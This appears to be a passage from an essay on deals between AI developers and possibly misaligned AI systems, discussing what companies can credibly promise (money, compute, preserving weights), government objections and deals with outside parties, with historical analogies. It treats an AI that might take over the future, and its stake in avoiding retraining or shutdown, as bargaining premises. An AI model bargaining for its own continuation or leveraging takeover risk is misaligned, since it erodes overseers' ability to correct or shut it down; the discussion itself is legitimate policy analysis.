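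Companies may also promise what they cannot deliver. In theory, if an AI has an x percent chance of taking the whole future, humanity should be willing to give it slightly more than x percent to prevent that. But no company has the authority to make such a bargain, and the taxonomy points out that the people living now could not commit their descendants to it either. Sherman made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when he offered Johnston terms that only the president could grant.

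Governments may object even to smaller deals. One of Nardo's readers suspects that any major government would find the idea unacceptable, and fears that individual researchers will start bargaining with AIs on their own. A company could avoid both problems by promising only things it controls, such as money, computing time or the preservation of a model's weights, and by naming the people who may make offers on its behalf.

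An AI that made a deal with an outside organization would also need the developer's agreement. The outsider might seem more trustworthy because it cannot retrain or shut down the model, but that lack of control also means it cannot promise that the developer won't. Taylor's asylum in Nigeria, similarly, lasted only until Liberia and the United States wanted him in court.
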